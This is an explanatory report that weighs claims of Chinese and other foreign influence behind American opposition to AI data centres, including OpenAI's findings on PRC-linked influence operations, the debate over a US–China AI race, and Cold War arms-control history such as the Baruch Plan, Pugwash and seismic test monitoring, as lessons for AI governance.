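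| Alleged channel | What is documented | What Lyman infers | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese and Russian state media | Articles and videos published under the outlets' own names | A campaign to slow American AI | Data centres and export controls |
| Groups funded by Neville Roy Singham | About $278 million to six American nonprofits in 2017–2023; articles that match Beijing's positions | Chinese direction, and probably Chinese money | Export controls, data centres and military AI |
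| Foreign billionaires' charities | More than $2 billion in grants to American groups | A significant part now supports the campaign against data centres | Data centres |

The Sanders panel is the only part of Lyman's case that concerns extinction. AI-risk advocacy does receive foreign money, because Jaan Tallinn, who helps fund it, is Estonian. But Lyman's evidence does not concern him or the American technology fortunes that fund most of the field.

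The state media coverage is real and open. In March 2026 China Daily published an article headlined "AI boom sends electricity bills in US skyrocketing", and the Russian broadcaster RT has promoted campaigns to ban data centres in four American states. Lyman thinks the motive is obvious because China pays up to half the energy costs of its own AI data centres. But state media also criticise America on subjects unrelated to slowing a rival, and Lyman gives no evidence that the coverage changed American opinion. When Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September, the same newspapers attacked him instead of promoting the idea. His support for chip controls may explain the attacks, but a campaign to recruit American AI-risk advocates would not be expected to include them.

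Singham is an American living in Shanghai who made his fortune from a software company. A 2023 New York Times investigation found that the groups he funds share staff, office space and articles, and that their output closely follows Chinese government positions. One of them, the think tank Tricontinental, has argued against American chip restrictions since 2021. The antiwar group CodePink, which his wife co-founded, has campaigned against data centres and received about a quarter of its budget from his network.

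The original source of the money is less clear. The People's Forum, a New York activist centre that Singham funds, says he sold his company and gave away most of the proceeds. Lyman cites a 2024 charge sheet in which Delhi police called the Chinese government the "ultimate paymaster" behind the network. A charge sheet sets out police allegations before a court has ruled. The claim then became stronger without any new evidence. In his conclusion, Lyman writes that the payments in India were "judicially identified" as coming from the Chinese government, and about three weeks later a senator told the Justice Department that "various investigations" had found the same thing.

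Agreeing with Beijing about chip controls is also weak evidence of taking orders from it. Nvidia has called the controls "misguided" too, and it has an obvious commercial reason to oppose them.

A second report from the Bitcoin Policy Institute concerns the Party for Socialism and Liberation, a small American group with ties to Singham's network. The report's online companion, *Anatomy of a Psy-op*, counts 21 party campaigns against data centres in 14 states, along with about $23.6 billion in stalled investment. Masley accepts that such groups helped block a project in one or two places, but thinks they needed many angry residents to do it. To measure the party's influence, researchers would have to compare these projects with similar ones where it did not campaign.

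The foreign billionaires are European and include Hansjörg Wyss, a Swiss citizen who has lived in Wyoming for decades, and Alan Parker, the British founder of the Oak Foundation in Geneva. The figure of more than $2 billion covers six funding sources. In a press release, the Bitcoin Policy Institute (2026) attributes the full amount to Wyss's and Parker's charities, but Lyman's own figures for them total only about $1.45 billion.

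Masley found that most of this money went to hundreds of groups over about ten years, for causes such as climate, conservation and health. Much of it therefore came before the data centre boom, and nobody knows how much of it has paid for campaigns against data centres. Another widely quoted figure, $39 million from foreign donors to 12 groups that oppose data centres, has the same problem. Masley's criticism is more credible because he disagrees with these groups about data centres.

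Lyman's best example is a 2024 grant of $1,255,000 from the Wyss Foundation to the education fund of Americans for Financial Reform. That group was one of more than 230 that signed a December 2025 letter calling for a national moratorium on data centres. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez introduced their bill 107 days later, which Lyman considers suspiciously fast. But Sanders had already called for a moratorium in December, and a senator who agrees with a letter could easily draft a bill in three and a half months.

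The link from these donors to China is weaker still. In 2018 Oak gave $1 million to reduce the environmental damage from the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas construction programme. The grant was European money meant to change what China did. Lyman himself leaves open whether his three channels coordinate.

Singham, Wyss, Parker and Sanders did not respond to Fox News's requests for comment. Several groups named in the report told The Washington Post that they had no Chinese funding or involvement, according to WXPR's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026), an NPR investigation.

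### What investigators found online

The strongest evidence of covert Chinese activity comes from OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). In June the company announced it had banned two clusters of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. The operators wrote their prompts in simplified Chinese and hid their location with virtual private networks.

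One cluster probably belonged to a social media team at a private Chinese company that worked for provincial governments. Its operators posed as Americans and asked ChatGPT for comments and comic strips that blamed data centres for higher electricity bills. Accounts on X, most of them probably fake, then posted the comments and comics with links to genuine news stories. The team also tried to use ChatGPT to insult Chinese dissidents abroad, which suggests that criticising data centres was one of several assignments.

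The other cluster produced cartoons of President Trump that criticised his tariffs and his pursuit of technological dominance. Its operators specified that the cartoons should not show Xi Jinping. They used terms common among Chinese police, but OpenAI could not establish who employed the operators.

OpenAI found no meaningful spread of the data centre posts beyond the operation's own accounts. It put the tariff operation in Category One, the lowest level on a scale of how far such campaigns spread, because it stayed on one platform and did not reach a wider audience. OpenAI also called the argument over American AI policy a "legitimate debate" and did not attribute ordinary opposition to foreigners. Its lead investigator, Ben Nimmo, told reporters that "the debate existed already," according to Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026).

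OpenAI needs data centres, so it would benefit if the public believed that China was behind the opposition to them. This makes its finding that the activity had little effect more credible. But OpenAI can only see operators who use its models. It says that China's strategy for covert online operations emphasises Chinese models that operators run on their own machines, so it may have seen only a small part of the activity.

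In August, X's safety team identified about 200,000 accounts in suspected Chinese influence operations and said that about 200 of them (0.1%) had posted about AI and energy, according to Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026). X's owner, Elon Musk, also builds data centres. Darren Linvill, who tracks foreign influence campaigns at Clemson University, told NPR in June that his team had not found much. He could not rule out secret payments to influencers, but thought China had little need for them because so many Americans already opposed data centres.

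Industry groups have a longer list of suspicious posts. Their examples in Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) include a Facebook page called "Indiana Life", which has 44,000 followers and is run from Bangladesh. The groups admit they cannot say how many such posts come from China or its proxies. The people who run pages like this may only want clicks, since angry posts about local news attract readers wherever the author lives.

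NPR was able to check one specific accusation. Kevin O'Leary, an investor in a huge data centre planned for Utah, claimed that two local organisations were working for the Chinese government. One of them, Alliance for a Better Utah, said he had accused it of receiving millions of dollars from the Communist Party. The group's tax documents show revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, similar to other years in the past decade. The other, a consultancy called Elevate Strategies, denied receiving foreign money. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum has also blamed "foreign-directed propaganda" for the resistance to data centres, but Fortune (2026) noted that neither he nor O'Leary offered concrete evidence.

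Opposition to data centres is too widespread for the known influence operations to explain it. In a Gallup poll, 71% of Americans opposed building data centres in their own communities. Experts told Semafor that the idea that foreigners had created the movement was far-fetched, and that Chinese media were probably exploiting an existing division.

### Congress and the foreign agents law

Congress was investigating Singham before data centres became part of the case. The House Ways and Means Committee, which oversees the tax rules for charities, questioned Tricontinental about its funding in February 2026, and in April it sent inquiry letters to three groups he funds. In the 1980s, Congress looked into similar claims about Soviet influence on the nuclear freeze movement.

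Senator Cotton (2026), a Republican from Arkansas, widened the inquiry on 10 June by asking the acting attorney general to investigate foreign efforts against American AI infrastructure. He relied heavily on Lyman's report but went further by describing a network of foreign actors "led by the Chinese Communist Party" and including the $2 billion from foreign-funded charities in the same campaign. Lyman had not claimed that this money came from China.

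The same month, the House Energy and Commerce Committee asked the FBI and White House advisers for a briefing. A 21 July letter from Rep. Gooden's office (2026) to the Justice Department cited both Lyman's report and OpenAI's, although OpenAI had found little effect.

Cotton complained that nobody in Singham's network had faced charges under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA). The 1938 law requires people who do political or publicity work in the United States for a "foreign principal" to register with the Justice Department, disclose the relationship and the money involved, and label the material they distribute. It does not forbid Americans to promote a foreign government's views.

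A foreign principal can be a government, a company, a foundation or an American citizen who has settled abroad, so Singham might qualify. But an organisation is his agent only if it acts at his order or request, or under his direction or control. Neither a large grant nor agreement with Beijing proves that. Lyman thinks the published evidence already meets the legal test. A message in which Singham or a Chinese official asked for a particular article would be much stronger evidence than similar opinions.

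The lack of charges does not prove the network innocent either, because in February 2025 then-Attorney General Pam Bondi told prosecutors to bring criminal FARA cases only over conduct that resembled traditional espionage.

The Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala reported that in July the Ways and Means Committee subpoenaed the People's Forum, Tricontinental and BreakThrough News, a media outlet that Singham also funds. It also relayed American reports, based on unnamed sources, that a federal grand jury in Manhattan was investigating Singham. By 21 October he had not been charged, and the Justice Department had not confirmed the investigation.

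The committee's chairman, Jason Smith, and John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, then tied the tax inquiry to AI. Nomani and Mizell (2026) reported in September, in *China ‘throwing gasoline on the fire’ in AI data centers race*, that the two chairmen had urged the Internal Revenue Service to investigate China-linked money behind opposition to data centres and had accused the Communist Party of exploiting tax-exempt nonprofits.

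In October Smith's committee threatened to question the groups' leaders and Singham under oath and identified 21 people it might call. The People's Forum and BreakThrough News still refused to hand over their financial records, according to The Tribune's *Neville Roy Singham linked non-profits reject US Congress diktat*. BreakThrough News argued that forcing journalists to testify about their reporting would violate the First Amendment.

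That objection is stronger for editorial decisions than for bank records. The central factual question about Singham's network is whether he gave away his own fortune or passed on someone else's money, and the bank records could help answer it. The committee may run out of time to get them, because House subpoenas lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless the next House renews them.

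### The industry's campaign

The AI industry also spends money to influence this debate, often citing competition with China. The super PAC Leading the Future has raised more than $100 million and opposes policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Andreessen Horowitz, one of its backers, had earlier paid for a website against a Californian bill that would have required safety tests on powerful models. The website carried a warning that the bill would let China take the lead.

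Taylor Lorenz reported in Wired in May that a marketing firm working for Build American AI, a nonprofit linked to Leading the Future, had offered influencers about $5,000 per TikTok video. In a sample script, the speaker had "just learned" that China was trying hard to beat the United States in AI, and warned that China might obtain their children's personal data. Some influencers did not disclose who was paying. Lyman recommends a law requiring American advocacy groups to disclose their foreign funding, but it would not reveal domestic payments like these.

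Innovation Council Action, another pro-AI group, has helped spread the accusation of foreign influence. Its founder, Taylor Budowich, a former Trump White House official, called for immediate congressional attention to what he described as a "factually dubious" story about AI that foreign accounts were promoting. One of the posts that industry groups complained about described water problems near a Meta data centre in Georgia, which The New York Times had also reported.

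Chinese state media soon used the industry's campaign for their own purposes. On 10 June, the day OpenAI published its findings, People's Daily Online's *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* (2026) retold the Wired story as proof that Americans were inventing a Chinese AI threat. It presented the paid videos, congressional hearings, a US intelligence assessment and government tests of DeepSeek's models as parts of one campaign. Lyman had reasoned in much the same way about opponents of data centres, treating similar conclusions reached by people with different motives as evidence of a plan.

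### Whether there is a race

Anyone who believes the United States is in a race with China has reason to see a call for a slowdown as helping Beijing. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher at Cambridge, has called the idea of a race for decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction". In an April 2026 paper, he and three colleagues traced how the American technology industry used the race story to win contracts and avoid regulation.

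One of his co-authors summarised the case in Transformer. In 2017 Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work.) One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate about Chinese competitors in 2018, when his company faced regulation over a privacy scandal.

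The argument also relies on China's actions. Its AI+ Initiative, the main plan for using AI across the economy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The latest five-year plan promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. Beijing has made no concerted effort to centralise control of the country's computing power, a step Transformer's writer considers necessary for a serious state AGI project. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) likewise concludes that China does not yet appear "bent on racing to superintelligence", and warns that American talk of a race could provoke one.

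AI-risk advocates helped create this story. Transformer names the think tanks CSET and RAND among those who shaped the Biden administration's strategy of slowing China by restricting its access to chips. Both received money from Coefficient Giving, which also funds Transformer. Some officials who designed the controls were worried about advanced AI itself, and some believed whoever built AGI first would gain a lasting advantage. Their successors in Washington kept the language of a race but used it to argue against regulation.

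People who think the race is real can also cite Chinese sources. In 2017 the State Council set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and in 2018 Xi called AI a "strategic handhold" in global technological competition. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI. The best Chinese models are only months behind the American ones, and a government could hide a larger project or start one quickly. Some Democrats also accept this argument. Senator Mark Warner called Sanders's bill "idiocy" because he thought it would give China the advantage, an objection that does not depend on who funds the bill's supporters.

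There is strong evidence of economic and military competition between the United States and China, but only weak evidence that China is rushing to build superintelligence. Competition alone would make a long American pause damaging to the United States. But if China is not rushing, the United States has more time to negotiate limits, and a short delay is less risky.

Talk of a race also makes AI-risk advocacy harder in China. Samm Sacks, of the think tank New America, was in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for "global dominance". A Chinese participant at a meeting there said this line made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

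## Arms control with the Soviet Union: the Baruch Plan, scientists' meetings and test monitoring

The United States and the Soviet Union suspected each other's motives throughout the Cold War but still agreed to several limits on nuclear weapons. Scientists and private groups helped with some of these agreements and tried and failed to bring about others. Historians can now check parts of this history against Soviet documents, so it is better evidence than the recent Chinese cases on whether outside experts can influence a rival state.

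### The Baruch Plan

On 14 June 1946, ten months after the bombing of Hiroshima, the financier Bernard Baruch presented a US plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. He proposed an international authority that would own or manage every atomic activity "potentially dangerous to world security", and license and inspect the rest. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of the ones it had and share its knowledge, but only once the control system was working (text of the speech in Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946).

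Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order.

| | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|
| First steps | States set up the authority, which surveys the world's uranium and thorium | States ban atomic weapons |
| When the United States gives up its bombs | At the end, once controls are working | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Response to cheating | Swift punishment that no great power can veto | Penalties under each state's own laws; the Security Council oversees the treaty and keeps its veto |
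| Position if the agreement collapses halfway | Washington still has its bombs and knows more about Soviet resources | Washington has no bombs and knows little about the Soviet programme |

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the order of steps in the American plan a "hidden U.S. veto", because Washington could have stopped partway through with little loss. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, made a similar complaint in 1946. He compared the negotiations to a card game in which the Soviet Union had only two cards, secrecy about its scientific progress and about its uranium, and Baruch was asking to see both before Washington decided whether to keep playing.

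The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, told the UN in October that the plan was a way to preserve the American monopoly. The order of the steps made this suspicion reasonable, but Moscow also had its own bomb programme to protect. The historian David Holloway notes in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* that Stalin had launched it as a crash effort in August 1945. Gromyko said 40 years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. A fairer sequence would therefore have made the Soviet refusal harder to defend, but probably would not have prevented it.

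Holloway also describes a scientific adviser's small success. On 12 October 1946 the physicist Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn wrote to Molotov, warning that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. About two weeks later Stalin told an American journalist that "strict international control was necessary", and in November he approved a proposal for special inspection bodies. The letter may well have changed what Soviet diplomats said, but nothing suggests that it made Stalin more willing to admit inspectors. In December the commission endorsed Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then kept the plan from being adopted.

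Zaidi and Dafoe studied the Baruch Plan for lessons about AI and other powerful technologies. They think it faced so many obstacles that better diplomacy would not have saved it. American officials wanted the bomb to deter the larger Soviet army, and they expected their monopoly to last for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, thought the Soviet Union lacked the necessary uranium and precision industry, but it tested a bomb in August 1949. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have exposed Soviet secrets that Moscow considered vital to its security.

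Their more hopeful finding is that such a radical proposal became official American policy at all. A terrible war had just ended, people had seen what the bomb did to two cities, and the scientists who built it campaigned for international control. But the scientists lost control of their proposal. Robert Oppenheimer and other consultants drafted the original version for the State Department, and President Truman handed it to Baruch, largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him. Baruch added the punishments and the attack on the veto, partly because he refused to be a mere "messenger boy" for somebody else's report. AI-risk advocates who persuade a government to adopt their plan could face the same problem, since officials can keep the goal but rearrange the steps in their country's favour.

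Most researchers treat the Baruch Plan's failure as a warning, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), but some want to revive the original idea of an international body and apply it to AI. Oppenheimer's version of the plan would have spread the international authority's plants across several countries, so that no country would be left with all of them if the agreement collapsed. An international AI laboratory could spread out its data centres in the same way, although a government that seized one would also get any models stored there.

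### The Pugwash conferences

For the next decade Soviet and Western scientists had almost no chance to discuss nuclear weapons with each other. In 1955 Albert Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell issued a manifesto on the dangers of nuclear war, and in July 1957 22 of these scientists met in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia. The meeting was the first of the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, which still take place. Today's dialogues on AI between scientists resemble these conferences.

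Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American industrialist with interests in coal, steel and railways, paid for the first Pugwash conference and several later ones. He also praised the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, exchanged gifts with him and received a red-carpet welcome in Moscow in 1958. The scientists came to see his sponsorship as a liability, and American members of the committee that ran the conferences were especially critical. Zaidi argues in *The Pugwash scientists’ conferences, Cyrus Eaton and the clash of internationalisms, 1954–1961* that historians have been too quick to dismiss Eaton as naive and that he was genuinely committed to peace. Even a sincere donor can damage a meeting's reputation, especially if he comments on the politics it is meant to discuss.

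The Soviet delegates did not act independently either. The Communist Party and the Academy of Sciences supervised them, and at the conferences they promoted positions the party had approved, such as complete disarmament and an end to nuclear tests. Fabian Lüscher's *Party, Peers, Publicity* describes the "overlapping loyalties" of the early participants, who answered to the party but also cared about their standing among foreign scientists. At least one regular attendee worked for the KGB, the Soviet security service.

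This supervision made the delegates less independent but more useful as messengers. The party chose senior scientists it trusted, and some of them knew Soviet leaders or worked for people who did. A Soviet dissident might have agreed fully with the Americans but would have had nobody in power to tell. Officials checking whether delegates had followed instructions also had to read about what the Americans had argued.

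Delegates could also be franker outside the formal sessions. Leo Szilard, a physicist who had helped start the American bomb project, attended the first conference and valued the informal conversations, in which someone could listen and respond with just a frown or a smile (Szilard, in *Leo Szilard*). Soviet scientists could show their reactions this way without saying anything that a colleague could report.

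### How an argument about missile defence reached Moscow

The best-documented claim for Pugwash's influence concerns anti-ballistic missiles, which shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. Soviet leaders saw them as plainly good because they would save lives. American scientists argued that they would make war more likely, and an example with invented numbers shows why.

Suppose two countries have 1,000 warheads each, and whoever strikes first can destroy 800 of the other's. The victim can still retaliate with 200, enough to ruin the attacker, so neither side attacks. Now suppose both build defences that can stop 200 warheads. Whoever strikes first can hope to escape retaliation, so in a crisis each has a reason to fire first. Each also has a reason to build more warheads, which may well be cheaper than building defences.

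Emanuel Adler's article *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992) traces arms control ideas to a group of American scientists and strategists in the late 1950s and early 1960s. They formed an epistemic community, won over US officials and then passed their ideas to Soviet colleagues, partly at Pugwash. In *Unarmed Forces*, Matthew Evangelista uses Moscow archives and interviews to follow the argument inside the Soviet Union. He concludes that foreign activists and scientists sometimes played a crucial role by bringing information and ideas into a closed society.

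Rani's Effective Altruism Forum case study, *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, tests Evangelista's argument step by step. The evidence is strongest for the first step, that American scientists influenced Soviet ones. In January 1964 the head of the Soviet delegation was deeply sceptical of the American case, but he was more sympathetic later that year, after further informal meetings. Two American scientists who knew him before and after credited the meetings with the change. He could have read the argument in American journals, but those discussed American interests, and he had less reason to trust strangers than people he had come to know.

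Soviet leaders took longer to change their minds. In June 1967 President Lyndon Johnson and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, met the Soviet prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, in Glassboro, New Jersey, and urged him to limit missile defences. Kosygin refused, arguing that defence was moral and that offensive weapons were the problem. That year a leading Soviet scientist and a military official disagreed about missile defences at a conference, and their dispute drew the attention of political leaders. In December Soviet government officials attended a meeting of a smaller Soviet-American study group that had grown out of Pugwash.

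In 1968 the Soviet Union agreed to talks on defensive as well as offensive weapons. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of May 1972 allowed each country two defended sites, later reduced to one, and lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

The dates fit Evangelista's account, but Soviet interests alone might explain the treaty. In September 1967 the United States announced its own missile defence system, which threatened the Soviet Union with an expensive race against a richer rival. Soviet engineers may also have concluded that missile defences would never work well, in which case the country would have lost little by giving them up. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wanted an arms-control success. He could also have learned the scientists' argument from American negotiators.

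Rani considers two explanations about equally likely. Either Soviet leaders already thought the technology was hopeless and would have signed anyway, or some of them still believed in it and the scientists' warnings were decisive. Few documents show what the scientists told the leaders, so the evidence cannot settle which explanation is right. Soviet officials used the American argument about stability in public and private, but they may just have adopted their counterparts' vocabulary to make negotiation easier.

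A historian of arms control who commented on the study also pointed out that Pugwash is famous partly because people think it succeeded, so the case cannot show how often such meetings work. Rani replied that the aim was to find out how much a very successful one could achieve. That is useful to a donor who can fund many dialogues in the hope that one matters, but a campaigner with a single dialogue should expect less. The treaty also had a limited effect on the arms race, because both countries kept adding offensive warheads.

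Many of the American scientists also opposed their own government's missile defences, which came within one vote of defeat in the Senate in 1969. Publicly fighting a weapon that Washington wanted helped show that they were not trying to trick Moscow into disarming alone.

### Seismometers beside the Soviet test site

In the 1980s a private American group collected data inside the Soviet Union. A 1963 treaty had banned all nuclear tests except those underground, which it allowed partly because the two governments could not agree on how to verify a complete ban. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The United States had not ratified it, and the Reagan administration said Moscow had probably broken it.

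Mikhail Gorbachev suspended Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985, but Ronald Reagan did not suspend American ones. Two physicists independently thought of monitoring the test sites. Evgeny Velikhov, a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences and an adviser to Gorbachev, proposed that worried individuals and organisations should pay for a non-governmental laboratory to detect explosions. Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, took a similar plan to a workshop in Moscow in May 1986. In *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race*, von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026) recall that Velikhov obtained government approval over a weekend. The NRDC and the Academy signed an agreement on 28 May, six days after Cochran proposed it.

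The agreement gave the NRDC about a month to get started. According to Cochran's *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* (1987), the NRDC raised about $1 million from foundations, individuals and the public in three weeks, and got a US export licence for the equipment in just over a week. The Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California lent most of the first instruments. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) put the cost of the first year at $2.4 million.

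American and Soviet seismologists set up their first station in Kazakhstan on 9 July. By the end of August they had three, each about 200 kilometres from the test site near Semipalatinsk. The Soviet side later drilled boreholes 70 to 100 metres deep to shield more sensitive instruments from surface noise.

Soviet leaders wanted publicity as well as data. One of the Americans told the Los Angeles Times that he had "a strong suspicion" of motives beyond science (*Seismology Experts*). The CPSU Central Committee's *On building seismic stations in close vicinity to the USSR and USA* (1986) records that, on the day the first station opened, the party leadership formally endorsed the project and told its propaganda department to promote it in *Pravda* and on television. The measurements were still useful, because American scientists chose the instruments and analysed the results.

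The stations recorded earthquakes, industrial explosions, background noise and American tests in Nevada, but they could not record Soviet tests. When Moscow resumed testing in February 1987, it required the teams to switch off the instruments shortly before each explosion. A military official flew in to seal them, and getting the teams back afterwards took so long that the stations were down about half the time. The project could still succeed because the scientists were trying to answer two questions that did not require recordings of Soviet tests.

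They first wanted to know whether a network could detect a secret test. A cheating state might explode a small bomb in a huge underground cavern to muffle the signal. In an earlier study, the project's chief seismologist Archambeau and two colleagues had estimated that 40 stations, 25 of them inside the Soviet Union, could be enough to enforce a one-kiloton limit even if tests were muffled this way. The estimate assumed that the stations could be placed at quiet sites and that high-frequency waves would travel well through Soviet rock. The early data from Kazakhstan were consistent with both assumptions.

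The other question was whether Moscow had broken the 150-kiloton limit. Seismologists estimate an explosion's yield from its magnitude with a formula of this kind:

m = a + b log₁₀ Y

Here m is the magnitude, Y is the yield in kilotons, and a and b are constants. The value of a depends on the rock, because seismic waves lose less energy beneath Kazakhstan than beneath Nevada. The same bomb therefore produces a larger magnitude in Kazakhstan, and analysts have to correct for the difference. Suppose b is 0.75, a typical value, and the correction is too small by 0.3 units of magnitude. The analysts will overestimate the yield by a factor of 10^(0.3/0.75), or about 2.5, so a legal test of 150 kilotons would look like an illegal one of about 375.

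The Kazakh stations could help to determine the correction without recording any Soviet tests. The US government knew the yields of its own explosions, so their signals in Kazakhstan showed how much energy the waves lost on the way. Waves travelling in the other direction lose the same amount. Cochran reported in 1987 that the preliminary results were consistent with Soviet compliance. In *Comments Regarding Monitoring and Security Aspects of the Verification Protocols*, Cochran (1990) told the Senate that the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, had reached the same conclusion about the limit in 1988. The Office drew on many statistical studies, so the NRDC project deserves only part of the credit for that conclusion.

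The stations also meant that opponents of a test ban could no longer say Moscow would never allow foreign instruments near its test site. On 8 August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to stop funding all but the smallest American tests for a year, provided that Moscow also refrained from testing. NRDC reported that the project had helped to persuade moderate members. The House dropped the measure in negotiations with the Senate that autumn, and Congress passed no similar law until 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

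The Reagan administration was divided about the project. Some officials quietly helped, but Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defence, criticised it in public. The administration also refused to let Soviet seismologists visit the planned Nevada stations unless they first watched an American nuclear explosion and a demonstration of CORRTEX, a device that measures yield from very close to the blast. The Soviet government declined these conditions.

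Cochran, who had a stake in the dispute, saw this as a tactic to delay a test ban. But Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official, supported his view in 1988, when he wrote that time "wasted" on irrelevant monitoring techniques would make it easier to "stave off" demands for a complete ban. Officials who thought like Gaffney wanted to keep testing, so better verification gave them no reason to accept a limit.

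Even so, both governments took up parts of the idea. The US government began funding the seismic programme in 1988, and that year each country measured a nuclear test at the other's site. They then agreed on rules for checking the 1974 treaty's 150-kiloton limit on tests. The rules named three seismic stations inside the Soviet Union, and the treaty took effect in 1990.

### The treaty that nobody could check

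Three open stations revealed little about what the Soviet government was doing elsewhere. In 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. The convention has no inspectors. A country that suspects cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. It set up Biopreparat, which did military research under the cover of making civilian drugs and vaccines, and the programme came to employ tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, whose deaths Soviet officials blamed on contaminated meat.

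Contact between scientists helped sustain that lie. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had campaigned for a ban on biological weapons, discussed the outbreak with Soviet doctors in Moscow in 1986 and found the explanation plausible. Two years later Soviet doctors presented it to American audiences. Meselson still had doubts, and in 1992 he led a team to the city. The team mapped the victims' movements and found that most had been in a narrow zone downwind of the plant. By then a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, had defected to Britain and described the programme, and President Boris Yeltsin had admitted that it existed.

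Most Soviet scientists who attended international meetings probably knew nothing about their country's biological weapons, so they could have been honest and still misled their colleagues. Many Soviet officials also assumed the United States was cheating, although it had publicly renounced such weapons in 1969. They were no more able to check than the Americans were. An AI agreement without inspections could fail in the same way, with each government hiding a project because it believed the other had one.

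### Accusations of serving Moscow

Western peace campaigners also had to deal with Soviet efforts to use their cause. Moscow worked mainly through the World Peace Council, which it largely funded. In 1950, when the United States had far more atomic weapons than the Soviet Union, the council's leaders issued the Stockholm Appeal to ban them. They later claimed hundreds of millions of signatures, many from communist countries. In the 1980s the council campaigned against new American missiles in Europe while excusing Soviet ones.

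The council shared people as well as slogans with independent campaigns. Its first president, the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, signed the Russell-Einstein Manifesto and helped Russell plan the first Pugwash conference. Russell was wary of campaigning beside communists and disliked much of the pro-Soviet propaganda, but he wanted people of different political views to take part, according to *Russell and the Communist-Aligned Peace Movement in the Mid-1950s*. Opponents of Pugwash could therefore find a real link to Moscow without having evidence that Moscow controlled the conferences.

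American politicians made a similar accusation against the nuclear freeze movement, which wanted both superpowers to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. On 12 June 1982 about a million people gathered in New York to demand an end to the arms race. That autumn Reagan said foreign agents had helped instigate the movement.

The House intelligence committee had already questioned the CIA and the FBI about Soviet influence operations. In December its chairman, Edward Boland, said the evidence showed that Soviet agents had no significant influence on the freeze movement. In a report released in March 1983, the FBI found that Moscow had tried hard to influence American peace groups, and that organisations close to Moscow had helped to plan the New York rally. But the bureau did not believe that the Soviet Union dominated or controlled the movement.

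These findings resemble later reports on Chinese posts about American data centres, where investigators found a real foreign operation that had little known effect on a large domestic movement. The findings also did not settle the main policy dispute. Reagan argued that a freeze would lock in Soviet advantages in some kinds of missile, and voters could judge that claim without knowing who had organised a march.

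### When experts had influence, and where AI differs

Velikhov got the seismic stations approved in a weekend because Gorbachev trusted him and had already stopped testing. Stalin also received scientific advice about verification in 1946, but he was determined to build a bomb. Experts had most influence when they could reach a leader who already had political reasons to want an agreement and needed a workable way to get one. They also needed to have made personal contacts before the opportunity arose. Velikhov had been meeting American scientists for years when Gorbachev took power. A campaigner who starts looking for Chinese colleagues only when a summit is announced will probably be too late.

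Von Hippel and colleagues add that demonstrations and visits drew far more government attention than papers did. In 1987 Velikhov took members of Congress and American scientists to see an unfinished radar near Krasnoyarsk, which Washington considered a breach of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The visitors concluded that the radar was for early warning and unsuited to directing a missile defence, but its location still violated the treaty. Two years later the Soviet foreign minister admitted the violation and the government began to demolish the radar.

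An American group and a Chinese institute could try something similar by testing a method for confirming how many chips a data centre is using. The NRDC's first-year budget was about $7 million in today's money, which the largest AI safety donors could easily afford. Permission would be harder to get, because the Americans might need an export licence for their equipment and the Chinese institute would need the backing of a government that suspects Washington of wanting to count its chips.

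AI is also technically harder to control than nuclear weapons. Seismometers can detect an underground nuclear test from thousands of kilometres away, and satellites can count missile silos. Satellites can also see a large data centre, but not whether its computers are training a dangerous model or serving customers. A thief can copy a finished model but not a warhead. Zaidi and Dafoe also point out that AI is already part of the ordinary economy, so strict controls would disrupt far more legitimate business than controls on uranium did.

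Governments paid for every nuclear test, so the House could try to stop American testing by refusing the money. Private companies pay for most frontier AI, so Congress would have to pass a law forbidding them to train a model. The companies could challenge that law in court or fund its opponents at the next election.

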